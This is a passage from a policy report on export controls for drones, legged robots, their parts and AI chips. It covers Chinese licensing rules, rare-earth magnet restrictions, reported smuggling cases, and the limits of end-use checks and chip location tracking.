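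## Can robots, drones and their parts be controlled?

China is the dominant supplier of small drones, legged robots and most of their parts, much as the United States is of AI chips. Since 2023 the Chinese government has restricted who may buy some of these products. It has used the same kinds of rules as the US government and run into many of the same problems.

### Drones and their parts since 2023

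DJI, a Shenzhen company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, stopped doing business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, two months after the invasion. Both armies kept flying its small camera drones, because dealers and volunteers could buy them in shops in other countries.

China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部) expanded its licensing of drone exports on 1 September 2023. One notice covered specialised equipment such as powerful drone engines, certain thermal cameras and radars, target-marking lasers, and long-range radios. A temporary control covered consumer drones that could fly beyond the operator's sight for at least 30 minutes, weighed more than seven kilograms at take-off or four kilograms empty, and had an extra feature such as a device for dropping loads. DJI's Mavic 3, one of the most common drones at the front, weighs about 0.9 kilograms, below both weight thresholds.

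For drones below these limits, the ministry relied on an end-use rule. Exporters may not send any civilian drone abroad if they know, or ought to know, that it is for military purposes. In September 2024 the ministry ended the temporary control on consumer drones but kept this ban. Like the American rules for thermal cameras, the ban depends on what the seller knows.

### An undercover test of the Chinese rules

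In March 2026 Nordsint, a group that investigates the arms trade, and The Insider, an independent Russian news outlet, reported how some Chinese sellers behave when they know an order is for military use. Nordsint wrote to manufacturers and dealers as a prospective Russian customer and told them that the goods were for military production or use. The Insider looked for the same companies in Russian customs data. Customs records often name the freight company instead of the seller, so they rarely show whether a manufacturer knew where its goods were going. Sellers who replied to Nordsint, however, had been told that the order was military.

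Ten sellers offered goods, and several of them sold optical fibre. Some drones unreel fibre behind them as they fly, and jamming has no effect because the operator's signal travels through the fibre. One company in Hangzhou sent an invoice of more than $700,000 for 500 spools of 50 kilometres each and AI modules that follow moving targets. Others offered camera units, radars that detect drones, and machines for winding fibre onto small spools.

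A Shenzhen company offered radio modems of a type found in Russian long-range drones. Its representative said the company had many customers in Russia and shared a Moscow warehouse's stock list, which included 102 data transmitters ready for delivery. A dealer in Western-made programmable chips had not sold to Russia for eight years, but proposed to register a new company if the business became regular.

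The customs data showed little of this trade. Four of the companies did not appear in recent Russian records, and the Hangzhou firm appeared only for minor shipments unrelated to weapons. The records did show that a Tianjin trading company named on one of the fibre invoices had sent Russia more than $10 million of goods in the first three months of 2025 and declared them as bicycles and bicycle parts.

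An invoice proves that a seller was willing, but not that anything crossed the border. Nordsint doesn't say how many firms refused or ignored its messages, so its investigation can't show what share of Chinese suppliers would break the rules. For some of the goods, it is also unclear which rule the seller would have broken. Nordsint describes all the goods as subject to Chinese controls since 2023, but that year's notices listed drones and specialised equipment, not ordinary telecommunications fibre.

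Published estimates of Russia's fibre imports conflict, but all are large. Nordsint puts them at 10.5% of world production in 2025, up from no more than 1% in earlier years, after Ukrainian drone attacks stopped production at a fibre plant in Saransk, Russia. World production exceeds 500 million kilometres a year, so that share would be over 50 million kilometres. But Nordsint also cites a Washington Post figure of 527,865 kilometres shipped from China to Russia in August 2025, a rate of only about 6.3 million kilometres a year. In the same data, 116 kilometres went to Ukraine, although Ukrainian drone makers may have bought more through other countries.

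Fibre prices rose steeply in early 2026. One dealer told Nordsint that a kilometre cost $13 before the Chinese new year holiday and $30 after it. A Ukrainian drone maker said in March that a 35-kilometre coil cost $700, or $20 a kilometre, while Nordsint's quotes for a Russian buyer were mostly between $28 and $34.50 a kilometre. Russian buyers may therefore pay 40% to 70% more, but the price moved so fast that quotes a few days apart are hard to compare. Ukrainian buyers paid more too, so the general rise is not evidence that Chinese controls were working.

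### China's licence rule for robots with legs

Legged robots should be easier to control than drones, because far fewer of them exist. Companies shipped about 46,000 four-legged robots worldwide in 2025 and nearly 35,000 in the first half of 2026, according to *出口管制来了，宇树们的海外生意还好做吗？* (易, 2026). Chinese firms supplied more than 90% of the 2026 shipments, and four of those firms supplied about three quarters.

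On 30 November 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and customs administration announced that exporters will need licences for some legged robots from 29 December. 商务部 (2026) sets separate limits for robots that walk and for robots with wheels on the ends of their legs. A robot needs a licence if it reaches any one of the limits for its type.

| Feature | Walking robots | Wheel-legged robots |
|---|---|---|
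| Weight at rated load, with battery | 80 kg or more | 80 kg or more |
| Weight at rated load, without battery | 65 kg or more | 65 kg or more |
| Works stably in heat or cold | 55 °C or above, or −30 °C or below | the same |
| Radio or satellite communication | any | any |
| Top speed | 20 km/h or more | 25 km/h or more |
| Maximum range | 15 km or more | 25 km or more |
| Longest jump | 60 cm or more | 100 cm or more |
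| Highest climb | 30 cm or more | 80 cm or more |

The robots above the limits are mostly industrial machines that inspect power lines, mines and chemical plants. Unitree advertises that its B2 can run at more than six metres a second (21.6 km/h), jump more than 1.6 metres and climb over a 40-centimetre obstacle, so it exceeds three of the limits. To avoid licences, a manufacturer would have to reduce the robot's jumping and climbing ability as well as its speed. The wheeled version, the B2-W, has a top speed of 20 km/h and weighs about 75 kilograms with its battery, but Unitree lists its range as 50 kilometres, twice the limit.

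Small robots for homes, shows and classrooms mostly fall below the limits. Unitree's Go2 weighs about 15 kilograms, and Unitree's *New Creature of Embodied AI* lists a speed of up to 2.5 metres a second, or 9 km/h. The wheeled Go2-W weighs about 18 kilograms, and Unitree says it can climb a little under 70 centimetres, not far from the 80-centimetre limit. When a robot is this close to a limit, exporters must state on the customs declaration that it is not controlled and list its actual figures. Customs officers will hold the shipment if they doubt those figures.

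The limit on communications could change this picture, depending on how officials read the Chinese term 电台, which usually refers to a dedicated radio set. If they include ordinary wireless links, nearly every robot dog on sale would need a licence, including the Go2, which has built-in 4G. Financial analysts have assumed a narrow reading. *机器人出口管制将实施，宇树等相关概念股走弱* (吕, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that industrial four-legged robots, the group most likely to reach the limits, bring in about 10% of Unitree's 2026 revenue, including sales inside China.

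Industrial four-legged robots come close to meeting the conditions under which computer controls worked in the 1990s. About 40% of the four-legged robots shipped in the first half of 2026, or 14,000, were for industrial use. Deep Robotics, a leading maker, sold 681 of its X-series robots in 2025 at an average of 287,500 yuan, about $42,000. Buyers at that price usually want spare parts and technical help, so the maker stays in touch with them. The ministry will normally have 45 working days to decide on each application, which it could manage for a few thousand orders a year but not for millions of drones.

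The limits fit the ministry's stated purpose less well. In a second statement, 商务部 (2026) justified the control by the robots' use in reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and promised to approve applications that meet the rules. Bomb disposal may need a strong machine, but a 15-kilogram robot with a camera can do some reconnaissance, such as looking around a corner. At a Moscow arms fair in 2022, a Russian company showed a robot dog with a grenade launcher. Observers identified the robot as a small Unitree model sold online, which the new rule would probably not cover. For robots above the limits, the effect will depend on which buyers the ministry refuses, and China has not joined the coalition's ban on sales to Russia.

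### Humanoids, joints and software

The notice exempts robots with one or two legs unless they can join together into a controlled machine. UBTech, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, therefore said the control would not directly affect its products.

Joints have a separate entry. An integrated joint combines a motor, gears, a position sensor and drive electronics in one unit. It needs a licence if its peak torque, or turning force, exceeds both 200 newton-metres and 100 newton-metres per kilogram of its own weight. The B2's strongest joint reaches about 360 newton-metres, so it would meet both conditions if it weighed less than about 3.6 kilograms.

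This entry covers only joints specially designed for the controlled robots, which don't include two-legged ones. Joints designed for humanoids therefore appear to fall outside it, however strong they are. Some press reports nevertheless warned that the entry could hurt Tesla, which uses many Chinese parts in its Optimus humanoid. The ministry could extend the entry to humanoid joints by amending one line.

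The software and technology entries reach further, applying to every type of legged robot, including humanoids (Stan, 2026, *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools*). The software entries cover operating systems, simulators, platforms that link robots to data centres, and systems for collecting data and training models. The technology entries include the design of arms and hands, navigation, decision-making and the coordination of groups of robots. The one stated exemption is for motion control in basic research. Chinese robot firms that license their software or develop it jointly with foreign partners will have to check each project against these entries.

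Software is also much easier to send abroad unnoticed than an 80-kilogram robot, and a broader Chinese proposal partly reflects this. On 16 October 2026 China published a draft list of export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology that open-source releases or papers have already made public, and simplifies licences for other open-source exports. The list would therefore not restrict the free vision models that can run on a robot or drone.

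### The American ban on new foreign robots

The United States had already restricted imports of robots. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must authorise most devices with radios before companies can sell them in the United States, stopped authorising new models of foreign-made "advanced robotic devices". CAICT's *United States* lists humanoids, four-legged robots and autonomous mobile robots among them. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 30)* (2026) says the ban covers mobile robots over two kilograms that use sensors, wireless connections and AI software to find their own way.

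According to *准入式贸易管控* (蒋, 熊 and 叶, 2026), companies can still import and sell models that the FCC authorised earlier, and can make some software updates and other changes to them until at least 1 January 2029. A new foreign model can enter only with conditional approval from the US Department of War.

Unlike an export control, this ban keeps foreign robots out of the United States but does not stop Russia or anyone else abroad from buying them. CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products* reports that a White House task force had concluded that foreign robots could create "a cybersecurity risk that threatens the security of critical infrastructure". The ban applies to robots from any foreign country, but China has roughly 85% of the humanoid market.

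An entry ban is hardly any harder to enforce when robots are mass-produced. The FCC decides once for each model, however many robots the maker plans to ship, and retailers who want to stay in business have little reason to stock illegal ones. A government that controls exports, by contrast, has to check each buyer. Chinese makers lose sales under the ban, since Unitree earned 13.3% of its 2025 revenue in the United States.

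On 5 August, eight days after the FCC's decision, 商务部 (2026) ordered strict case-by-case review of US-bound exports of listed drones, key drone parts and related technology, and withdrew simplified licensing for them. Lawyers 蒋, 熊 and 叶 describe the ministry's replies to the FCC's measures as reciprocal. The November robot rule is harder to see as retaliation, because it applies to every country and exempts the two-legged robots that American companies are most eager to build.

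### Part by part

A buyer who can't get a finished robot can try to build one. Most of the parts come from the supply chains for cars, phones and factory machines, which are far larger than the robot industry.

| Part | Producers | Approximate world volume | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small electric motors | Hundreds, mostly in China | Billions a year | Other makers' motors, or home-made ones |
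| Strong rare-earth magnets | China makes about nine tenths; a few firms in Japan, Germany and the United States | More than 200,000 tonnes a year | Much weaker ferrite magnets |
| Precision gear reducers | Two leading Japanese firms and a growing number in China | About three million a year for new factory robots | Simpler planetary gears from many makers |
| Lithium battery cells | Dozens, with China making most cells | More than a billion kilowatt-hours a year | Korean, Japanese and Taiwanese cells |
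| Camera sensors | Sony, Samsung, the Chinese-owned OmniVision and about a dozen others | Several billion a year | Another maker's sensor |
| Lidar | Two leading Chinese firms and about a dozen others | More than a million in 2024 | Ordinary cameras or radar |

Motors are the hardest of these parts to control. A small workshop can assemble a drone motor from copper wire, thin steel sheets, bearings and magnets. Ukrainian companies, which need four motors for each small quadcopter, have begun to make their own, but they still depend on imported magnets.

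Gear reducers turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The Japanese firms Nabtesco and Harmonic Drive Systems long dominated the market for reducers in factory robots, whose joints must stop in the same place every time, and China worried about its supply as a buyer. Chinese makers have since taken a large part of their home market. Factories installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, which would require about 3.3 million reducers at six joints per robot. Robot dogs mostly use planetary gears, which are less precise but cheap and good at absorbing shocks, so controls on precision reducers would hardly affect them.

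Battery cells are so widely used that robots account for a tiny share of the market. The B2-W has a battery of about two kilowatt-hours. If all 46,000 four-legged robots of 2025 had carried one that big, they would have used less than 0.01% of the year's cells. A government can still disrupt one buyer's supply for a while. In October 2024 China sanctioned Skydio, the largest American drone maker, which then lost its battery supplier and had to ration customers to one battery per drone. Skydio didn't expect to have new suppliers until the following spring. In October 2025 China announced that it would require export licences for cells that store at least 300 watt-hours per kilogram, which is more than most drone batteries store, but it suspended the rule before it took effect.

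People buy about 1.2 billion smartphones a year, most of which have several cameras, so the few cameras on each robot add little to demand for camera sensors. Thermal cameras sell in much smaller numbers, and both China and the United States still control some of them.

Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, has the most concentrated production of any of the electronic parts. Hesai and RoboSense, both Chinese, each shipped about half a million units in 2024, mostly for cars. American, Israeli and European firms make lidar too, usually at a higher price. A robot can also judge distance without lidar by comparing the pictures from two cameras.

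The main consequence of doing without Chinese parts is higher cost. Modern Robotics' *China to require export licences for big legged robots* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that the actuators that move one humanoid's limbs cost about $22,000 from China in 2025 and $58,000 on average from elsewhere. A robot maker cut off from China would therefore pay about $36,000 more per robot. That could ruin a company that sells cheap humanoids, but an army that needs a few hundred could afford it.

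### Magnets: a chokepoint inside a common product

Magnets are the exception in the table, because a few refineries and magnet makers supply millions of motors. The strongest type, made of neodymium, iron and boron, stores roughly ten times as much magnetic energy as a ferrite magnet of the same volume. A motor with ferrite magnets therefore has to be bigger and heavier to produce the same force, which is a serious drawback in a drone. Neodymium magnets lose their magnetism when they get too hot, so for motors that work hard, manufacturers add small amounts of dysprosium or terbium, two heavy rare-earth metals that prevent this. China refines nearly all of the world's supply of both metals.

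On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced broad tariffs, China began to require licences for seven rare-earth metals and for magnets containing dysprosium, terbium or samarium. China exported about 1,200 tonnes of magnets in May, roughly three quarters less than a year earlier, although many kinds of magnet needed no licence. The shortage led Ford to close a car factory in Chicago for a week and Suzuki to stop making its Swift model. Elon Musk said that it had also affected Optimus, and that China wanted an assurance that the magnets were not for military use.

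This control disrupted buyers faster than any other control on a mass-market part in this report. The ministry had only a few exporters to supervise, foreign factories kept little stock, and no other country could refine enough of the heavy metals. These conditions also made the control a strong bargaining tool. After trade talks in June 2025, the ministry issued licences faster, and magnet exports in August exceeded 6,000 tonnes, up from August 2024.

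In October 2025 China announced that it would require licences for five more rare-earth metals and, from December, for some products made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of their value. The United States has a similar rule for American parts, but its usual threshold is 25%. After Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of October, China suspended the new requirements until 10 November 2026.

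The suspension never covered the licensing requirements of April 2025. China began to grant some magnet makers general licences, which allow repeated shipments to an approved customer for a year, so civilian buyers have had fewer difficulties than in 2025. Military suppliers have found licences much harder to get. In June 2026 the commerce ministry was still working on enforcement, revising its procedure for handling reported violations of its strategic mineral controls (MOFCOM, 2026).

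The April 2025 licensing rule covers magnets but not ordinary finished motors that contain them, so in mid-2025 several carmakers considered moving some motor production to China and importing the motors. An arms maker could likewise buy finished drone motors. The rule therefore puts most pressure on countries that want to make their own motors, including the United States and Ukraine, and little on a country such as Russia that is content to buy Chinese ones.

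Buyers are also trying to reduce their dependence on China. After China restricted rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, Japan paid for an Australian alternative and cut China's share of its supply from about 90% to about 60% over roughly a decade. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The company plans to open a magnet plant in 2028. Manufacturers are learning to use less dysprosium by treating only the surface of the magnet, where it is most effective. Chinese supplies of heavy rare earths, such as dysprosium, will be the hardest to replace, because most of the ore rich in them comes from southern China and Myanmar and goes to Chinese refineries.

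## Can end use be monitored when products sell by the million?

China's ban on exporting civilian drones for military use has the same weakness as the American catch-all rule, which is that it binds only sellers who know, or ought to know, what the buyer intends. Governments and companies use end-use monitoring to try to find out, but they developed most of its methods for large orders from identifiable customers, and a $249 computer is rarely sold that way.

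### What a seller has to find out

The cheapest method is to have the buyer sign an end-user certificate. In it, the buyer names the final owner, the place of use and the purpose, and promises not to resell the goods without permission. Prosecutors can charge a buyer who signs a false certificate, but the requirement doesn't stop anyone who is willing to lie.

US authorities accuse three men of faking such certificates so that orders for Nvidia servers appeared to come from Thailand (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). In October 2023 one of them allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of which contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. The order failed because of a company's compliance controls, and so did a later attempt to buy 500 more.

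Sellers must also look for warning signs, which US officials call red flags, such as a buyer who turns down routine installation and training, a freight company given as the final address, or a product that doesn't fit the buyer's business. A seller who notices one has to resolve it before shipping, and US law treats deliberately avoiding the facts as a form of knowledge. In a Florida case, prosecutors allege that smugglers sent 400 of Nvidia's A100 chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia using a fake property company in Tampa, a type of business with no obvious use for them.

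Data-centre AI chips also leave physical clues. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised sellers to ask whether a buyer's site has enough power and cooling. Ten thousand H100s need seven megawatts, so a seller can ask to see the electricity contract. But ten thousand of the $249 Jetson kits draw at most a quarter of a megawatt, normally spread over thousands of places. An order for ten kits would look the same from a school, a maker of farm equipment or a drone workshop.

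### Barred firms and the companies they own

Sellers check their customers' names against the Entity List and other lists of restricted buyers, but a listed firm can buy through a subsidiary with a different name. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close that gap on 30 September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed firms (BIS, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2025).

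Listed firms' stakes in a company are combined, and the restriction passes down a chain of ownership. Suppose one listed firm owns 30% of a trading company and another owns 25%. Together they own 55%, so the rule covers the trading company. If the trading company owns half of an online shop, the rule covers the shop too, although the listed firms' combined indirect share of it is only 27.5%.

The rule applied for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it on 10 November 2025, planning to bring it back a year later. Just before the year was up, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027 without giving a reason.

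The suspension of the Affiliates Rule matters less for the most advanced AI chips than for cheaper goods. A separate rule, which Quartz (2026) dates to November 2023, still requires a licence for those chips when the buyer has a Chinese headquarters or parent. No such rule covers a Jetson, so during the suspension a listed firm's unlisted subsidiary can generally buy one without a licence, unless the seller knows that the listed parent will receive it.

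BIS estimated that a year's suspension would spare it only 245 licence applications. Sellers would do most of the work the rule requires, because they would have to find out who owns each buyer. That is reasonable for a $100 million order, but a shop can't do it for a $249 one. The 50% test would also miss a front company whose registered owner is a friend or an employee. It would probably not have stopped Sophgo from ordering the dies that ended up in Huawei's chips, since Huawei was not known to own Sophgo.

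### Conditions and penalties

When BIS grants a licence, it can attach duties that continue after the sale. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each to G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reports that both companies must meet security and reporting requirements, and that BIS will monitor compliance. At $30,000 a chip, each approval covers up to $1.05 billion of sales to a single customer, so BIS knows which company is responsible if a report is late.

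BIS can also require exporters to report sales that don't need a licence. Its November 2026 rule on remote access exempts buyers with an American headquarters or parent from the new licence requirement for five countries, but the exporter must report the sale, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Penalties give sellers a reason to take these duties seriously. In February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, for illegally shipping $126 million of equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. The penalty was the legal maximum, twice the value of the goods, and far larger relative to that value than the one Seagate paid in 2023. In the 12 months to May 2026, BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures for smuggling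 semiconductor technology to China.

Distributors of ordinary chips face much less pressure, because they can usually say that they didn't know where the parts were going. That could change through a lawsuit in Texas, where Ukrainians injured in Russian airstrikes are suing Texas Instruments, AMD, Intel and the distributor Mouser Electronics for allegedly letting components get into the wrong hands. The companies asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that they did not make the sales in question, and Mouser denies the allegations. The judge was due to hear arguments in May 2026. If the plaintiffs won, a distributor could have to pay damages for carelessness even when prosecutors could not prove that it broke an export rule.

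### How many buyers officials can visit

Officials can check end use before deciding on a licence or after the goods arrive, but only if the host government cooperates. Since October 2022, BIS has threatened to put firms on its Unverified List if their government blocks a check for 60 days, and on the Entity List after another 60 days.

BIS completed roughly 1,500 end-use checks in fiscal year 2023, a record at the time, for all kinds of goods in about 60 countries. It had about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad, one of whom covered both Southeast Asia and Australia. Other embassy staff and agents on short trips made some of the checks.

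The number of checks will probably rise. Congress approved an extra $44 million for BIS and provided for new officers in Taiwan and Finland, according to Gerut. For fiscal year 2027 the administration requested $450 million and 1,077 positions, which would double the workforce for export controls. In a CyberScoop opinion article, *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*, Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, puts federal spending on policing export controls at $122 million in 2025. That is about 5% of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case alone.

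The usefulness of 1,500 checks depends on the number of buyers. One billion dollars buys about 33,000 data-centre chips at $30,000 each, or about four million Jetson kits at $249 each. The table shows how many buyers there would be at different order sizes, and how many of them BIS could visit if it checked nobody else.

| Product | Units per buyer | Value of each order | Buyers | Share BIS could visit in a year |
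|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre chips | 1,000 | $30 million | 33 | 100% |
| Data-centre chips | 8 (one server) | $240,000 | 4,167 | 36% |
| Jetson kits | 1,000 | $249,000 | 4,016 | 37% |
| Jetson kits | 10 | $2,490 | 402,000 | 0.4% |
| Jetson kits | 1 | $249 | 4 million | 0.04% |

A thousand Jetsons cost about as much as one eight-chip server, so BIS could check bulk buyers of either equally well. After the sale, the server normally stays intact in one building, while a company that buys a thousand modules builds them into a thousand products and sells those. An inspector who visits a year later would expect the modules to be gone.

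If four million buyers each bought one kit, BIS would need about 27,000 officers, each making 150 checks a year, to visit them all within a year. If it instead visited a random sample of 1,500 buyers, and 1% of all buyers were diverting their kits, it would find about 15 of the 40,000 diverted kits.

Good warning signs would help, but not enough. Suppose that software flags 90% of the diverters and wrongly flags 5% of honest buyers:

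Diverters flagged: 40,000 × 0.9 = 36,000

Honest buyers flagged: 3,960,000 × 0.05 = 198,000

About 15% of the 234,000 flagged buyers are diverters, so checking 1,500 of them would find about 230 diverters, 15 times as many as the same number of random checks. More than 99% of the diverted kits would still get through. If 33 buyers each bought 1,000 data-centre chips, the same error rate would produce one or two false alarms, and officials could visit every buyer anyway.

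### What inspections found in two cases

An inspection is reliable only if the inspector can tell a real chip from a fake one. FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) reports that prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that the defendants set out dummy servers before inspections and used false serial numbers to deceive the authorities. Counting the machines or comparing their labels with the paperwork would not have exposed the alleged deception.

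Faking a site this way is cheap relative to the value of the goods, since a dummy worth a few hundred dollars can stand in for a server worth more than $200,000. An inspector can detect the dummies by choosing machines at random and switching them on, because an empty case can't run a program. That takes longer and requires someone who knows the equipment, so each officer would complete fewer checks.

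Nvidia found only about 86,000 of the at least 136,000 chips that Megaspeed had imported, leaving about 37% unaccounted for. The gap became visible only because someone had added up Megaspeed's imports from trade records. An inspector who visited one data centre full of working chips would have had no reason to suspect that others were missing.

A missing chip may have been smuggled, but it may also be in a warehouse, in transit or at a site that nobody visited. Nvidia's later statement that it had located substantially all of the chips is consistent with those other explanations. It is also consistent with chips having been returned or replaced by others, unless the inspectors compared the serial numbers stored in the chips with Nvidia's sales records. In his written testimony of 3 December 2026, Huang said that Nvidia would continue to investigate Megaspeed. *Nvidia CEO faces fresh questions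 over chip diversion ahead of Senate testimony* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported new Justice Department subpoenas over chip diversion at about the same time.

The two cases show that a useful inspection requires a total to compare the count with and a test that a fake would fail. Officials could have had both for large customers, but they have neither for Jetsons because no one adds up how many modules a buyer has bought from different shops.

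### Estimating a chip's location from signal delay

A chip can also help to prove where it is. Many data-centre chips contain a secret key, a long number that the manufacturer puts in at the factory and that is very hard to extract. A trusted server sends the chip a random number over the internet, and the chip uses its key to sign the number and sends it back. The signature proves which chip replied. The time between question and reply limits how far away it can be:

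maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within four milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. Over a radio link, which carries signals at up to 300 kilometres per millisecond, it could be at most 600 kilometres away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be in China. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer over fibre.

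A smuggler can slow a chip's reply but can't speed it up, so they can make the chip seem farther away than it is but not nearer. An ordinary computer in Singapore can't answer for a chip in Shanghai, because it lacks the chip's key and would have to forward the question to Shanghai and wait for the answer. The dummy servers alleged in the Supermicro case could not have answered at all.

The method works poorly near borders. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from China, so a chip that replies to a server there within two milliseconds could be on either side of the border. Cables also take detours, and equipment along the way adds delay, so chips in permitted locations look farther away than they are. An operator needs trusted servers fairly close to the chips it wants to check.

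The bigger limitation is that the chip has to be online and its owner has to let it reply. A smuggled chip behind a firewall looks the same as a lawful one switched off for repairs. A missing reply is useful only if it prompts a response such as an inspection or a refusal to sell the buyer more chips, and the refusal would do little to deter a company that plans to buy once and disappear.

### Nvidia's tracking software and its November 2026 programme

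Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia announced the tool in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips' performance across data centres. When Reuters asked, the company confirmed that the tool could indicate which country the chips were in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. A year later, Huang told senators that Nvidia had deployed it to help prevent smuggling.

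Nvidia now requires foreign companies that rent out AI computing to use its free Fleet Intelligence software, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Before the requirement, the software covered 100,000 data-centre chips, less than 2% of the 5.9 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. The requirement should increase coverage, but it leaves out buyers who do not rent out computing, such as universities and manufacturers. Nvidia also did not say in its announcement what will happen to customers that fail to install the software.

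The requirement was part of a wider compliance programme that Nvidia introduced in November 2026, while Congress was investigating its dealings with Megaspeed. On 17 November Nvidia's board set up a committee on national security and export controls, which will meet at least quarterly and hire outside experts. The company then created a chief compliance officer post, reporting to the chief executive and the board, and a national security team under a new vice president. It also promised to apply the new US remote-access rules worldwide.

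These changes make it harder for senior managers to say that a warning never reached them. The conflict of interest remains, because the company that loses revenue when it turns a customer away still decides which customers look suspicious. A better test than the new posts will be how many customers Nvidia refuses and whether BIS gets the location data regularly or only when it asks. The programme is built around data centres and does not require buyers of Jetsons to identify themselves or report where the modules are.

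### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make such checks a legal duty. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips covered by the bill when they go abroad. The mechanism would have to show, as reliably as practicable, whether a chip had gone to a forbidden destination.

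The department could choose among several mechanisms, and the law's effect would depend on its choice. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, statements by the companies, and signals from the chips. The strictest option would require a chip to signal its location when it comes online, while the weakest would add little to the end-user certificates that smugglers already fake.

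The blogger Laiba Rehman, who has no legal training, raises a good objection in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). The bill calls for "periodic" inspections, but an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment first. Rehman argues that visits should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections can be. The allegations about dummy servers support this argument. Rehman also thinks a year is far too long to wait, and points out that the department could act sooner.

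The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group for American chipmakers, including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that in technical discussions Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it. Nvidia's decision two weeks later to require location software abroad is better evidence that tracking is feasible, at least for customers who cooperate. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University, examines what tracking would cost and require in practice.

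Nvidia has objected more strongly to mechanisms that could switch a chip off remotely. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), the company said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them. A location check is less dangerous, since the chip only responds to a query and keeps running whatever the result. Foreign customers may not trust the distinction. A few days before Nvidia's statement, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the H20, the chip it had designed for China.

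In mid-November 2026 lawmakers were considering the bill and two others on chip security for the annual defence package. It would cover chips already subject to the advanced-chip controls, which do not include the Jetson.

### Would any of this work for a $249 module?

Location nearly settles whether a data-centre chip violates export controls, because an unlicensed H100 in China is a violation whatever its use. A Jetson, however, can be in China lawfully. The Leetop computer found in the V2U drone was a Chinese product that became contraband only when someone sent it to Russia for a weapon. A location signal from Shenzhen would have looked normal, and its Jetson module may never have gone online again after that.

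Nvidia could require new modules to connect to its servers once before working, as phone makers do. Nvidia would then have a location and date for the first use, but a drone maker's supplier could activate the modules in China and then ship them. A stricter design would stop a module from working unless it went online every 90 days. This would disable robots in mines, on ships and on remote farms, while a weapons maker could still use its drones before the 90 days ran out. Neither design would affect modules people already own, or a Chinese computer that does the same job.

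Withdrawing support after the sale has little effect either. Nvidia told Gerut that it provides no service or support for diverted systems, and called diversion "a recipe for failure". Lack of support is a handicap for someone trying to run thousands of linked chips, but it matters little for a Jetson in a single-use drone, because the software is free to download and the drone doesn't need updates.

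Bulk sales would be easier to monitor. Nvidia or its main distributors could record the buyer's name, the stated use and the serial number of every module in an order of, say, 100 or more. When investigators recovered a module from a weapon, they could trace it to the first large buyer in a day. That buyer would have to say whom it had sold to, and a buyer whose modules kept turning up in weapons would lose its supply. The United States has required something similar of thermal-camera exporters since 2009.

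BIS could use serial-number records to choose which of thousands of distributors should get one of its 1,500 checks. The records would not prevent the first diversion, and smugglers could split a large order among several small companies. Smugglers could also destroy the numbers on the modules, although a working module may still hold its number in its memory.

Checking buyers adds less to the price of each unit when orders are larger. If a check takes half an hour of an employee's time at $40 an hour, it adds $20, or 8%, to the price of a single $249 kit. Across four million separate sales, the checks would cost $80 million. For an order of 1,000 kits, one check adds two cents to the price of each. A seller of 1,000 data-centre chips could spend $10,000 investigating the customer and add $10 to the price of each $30,000 chip.

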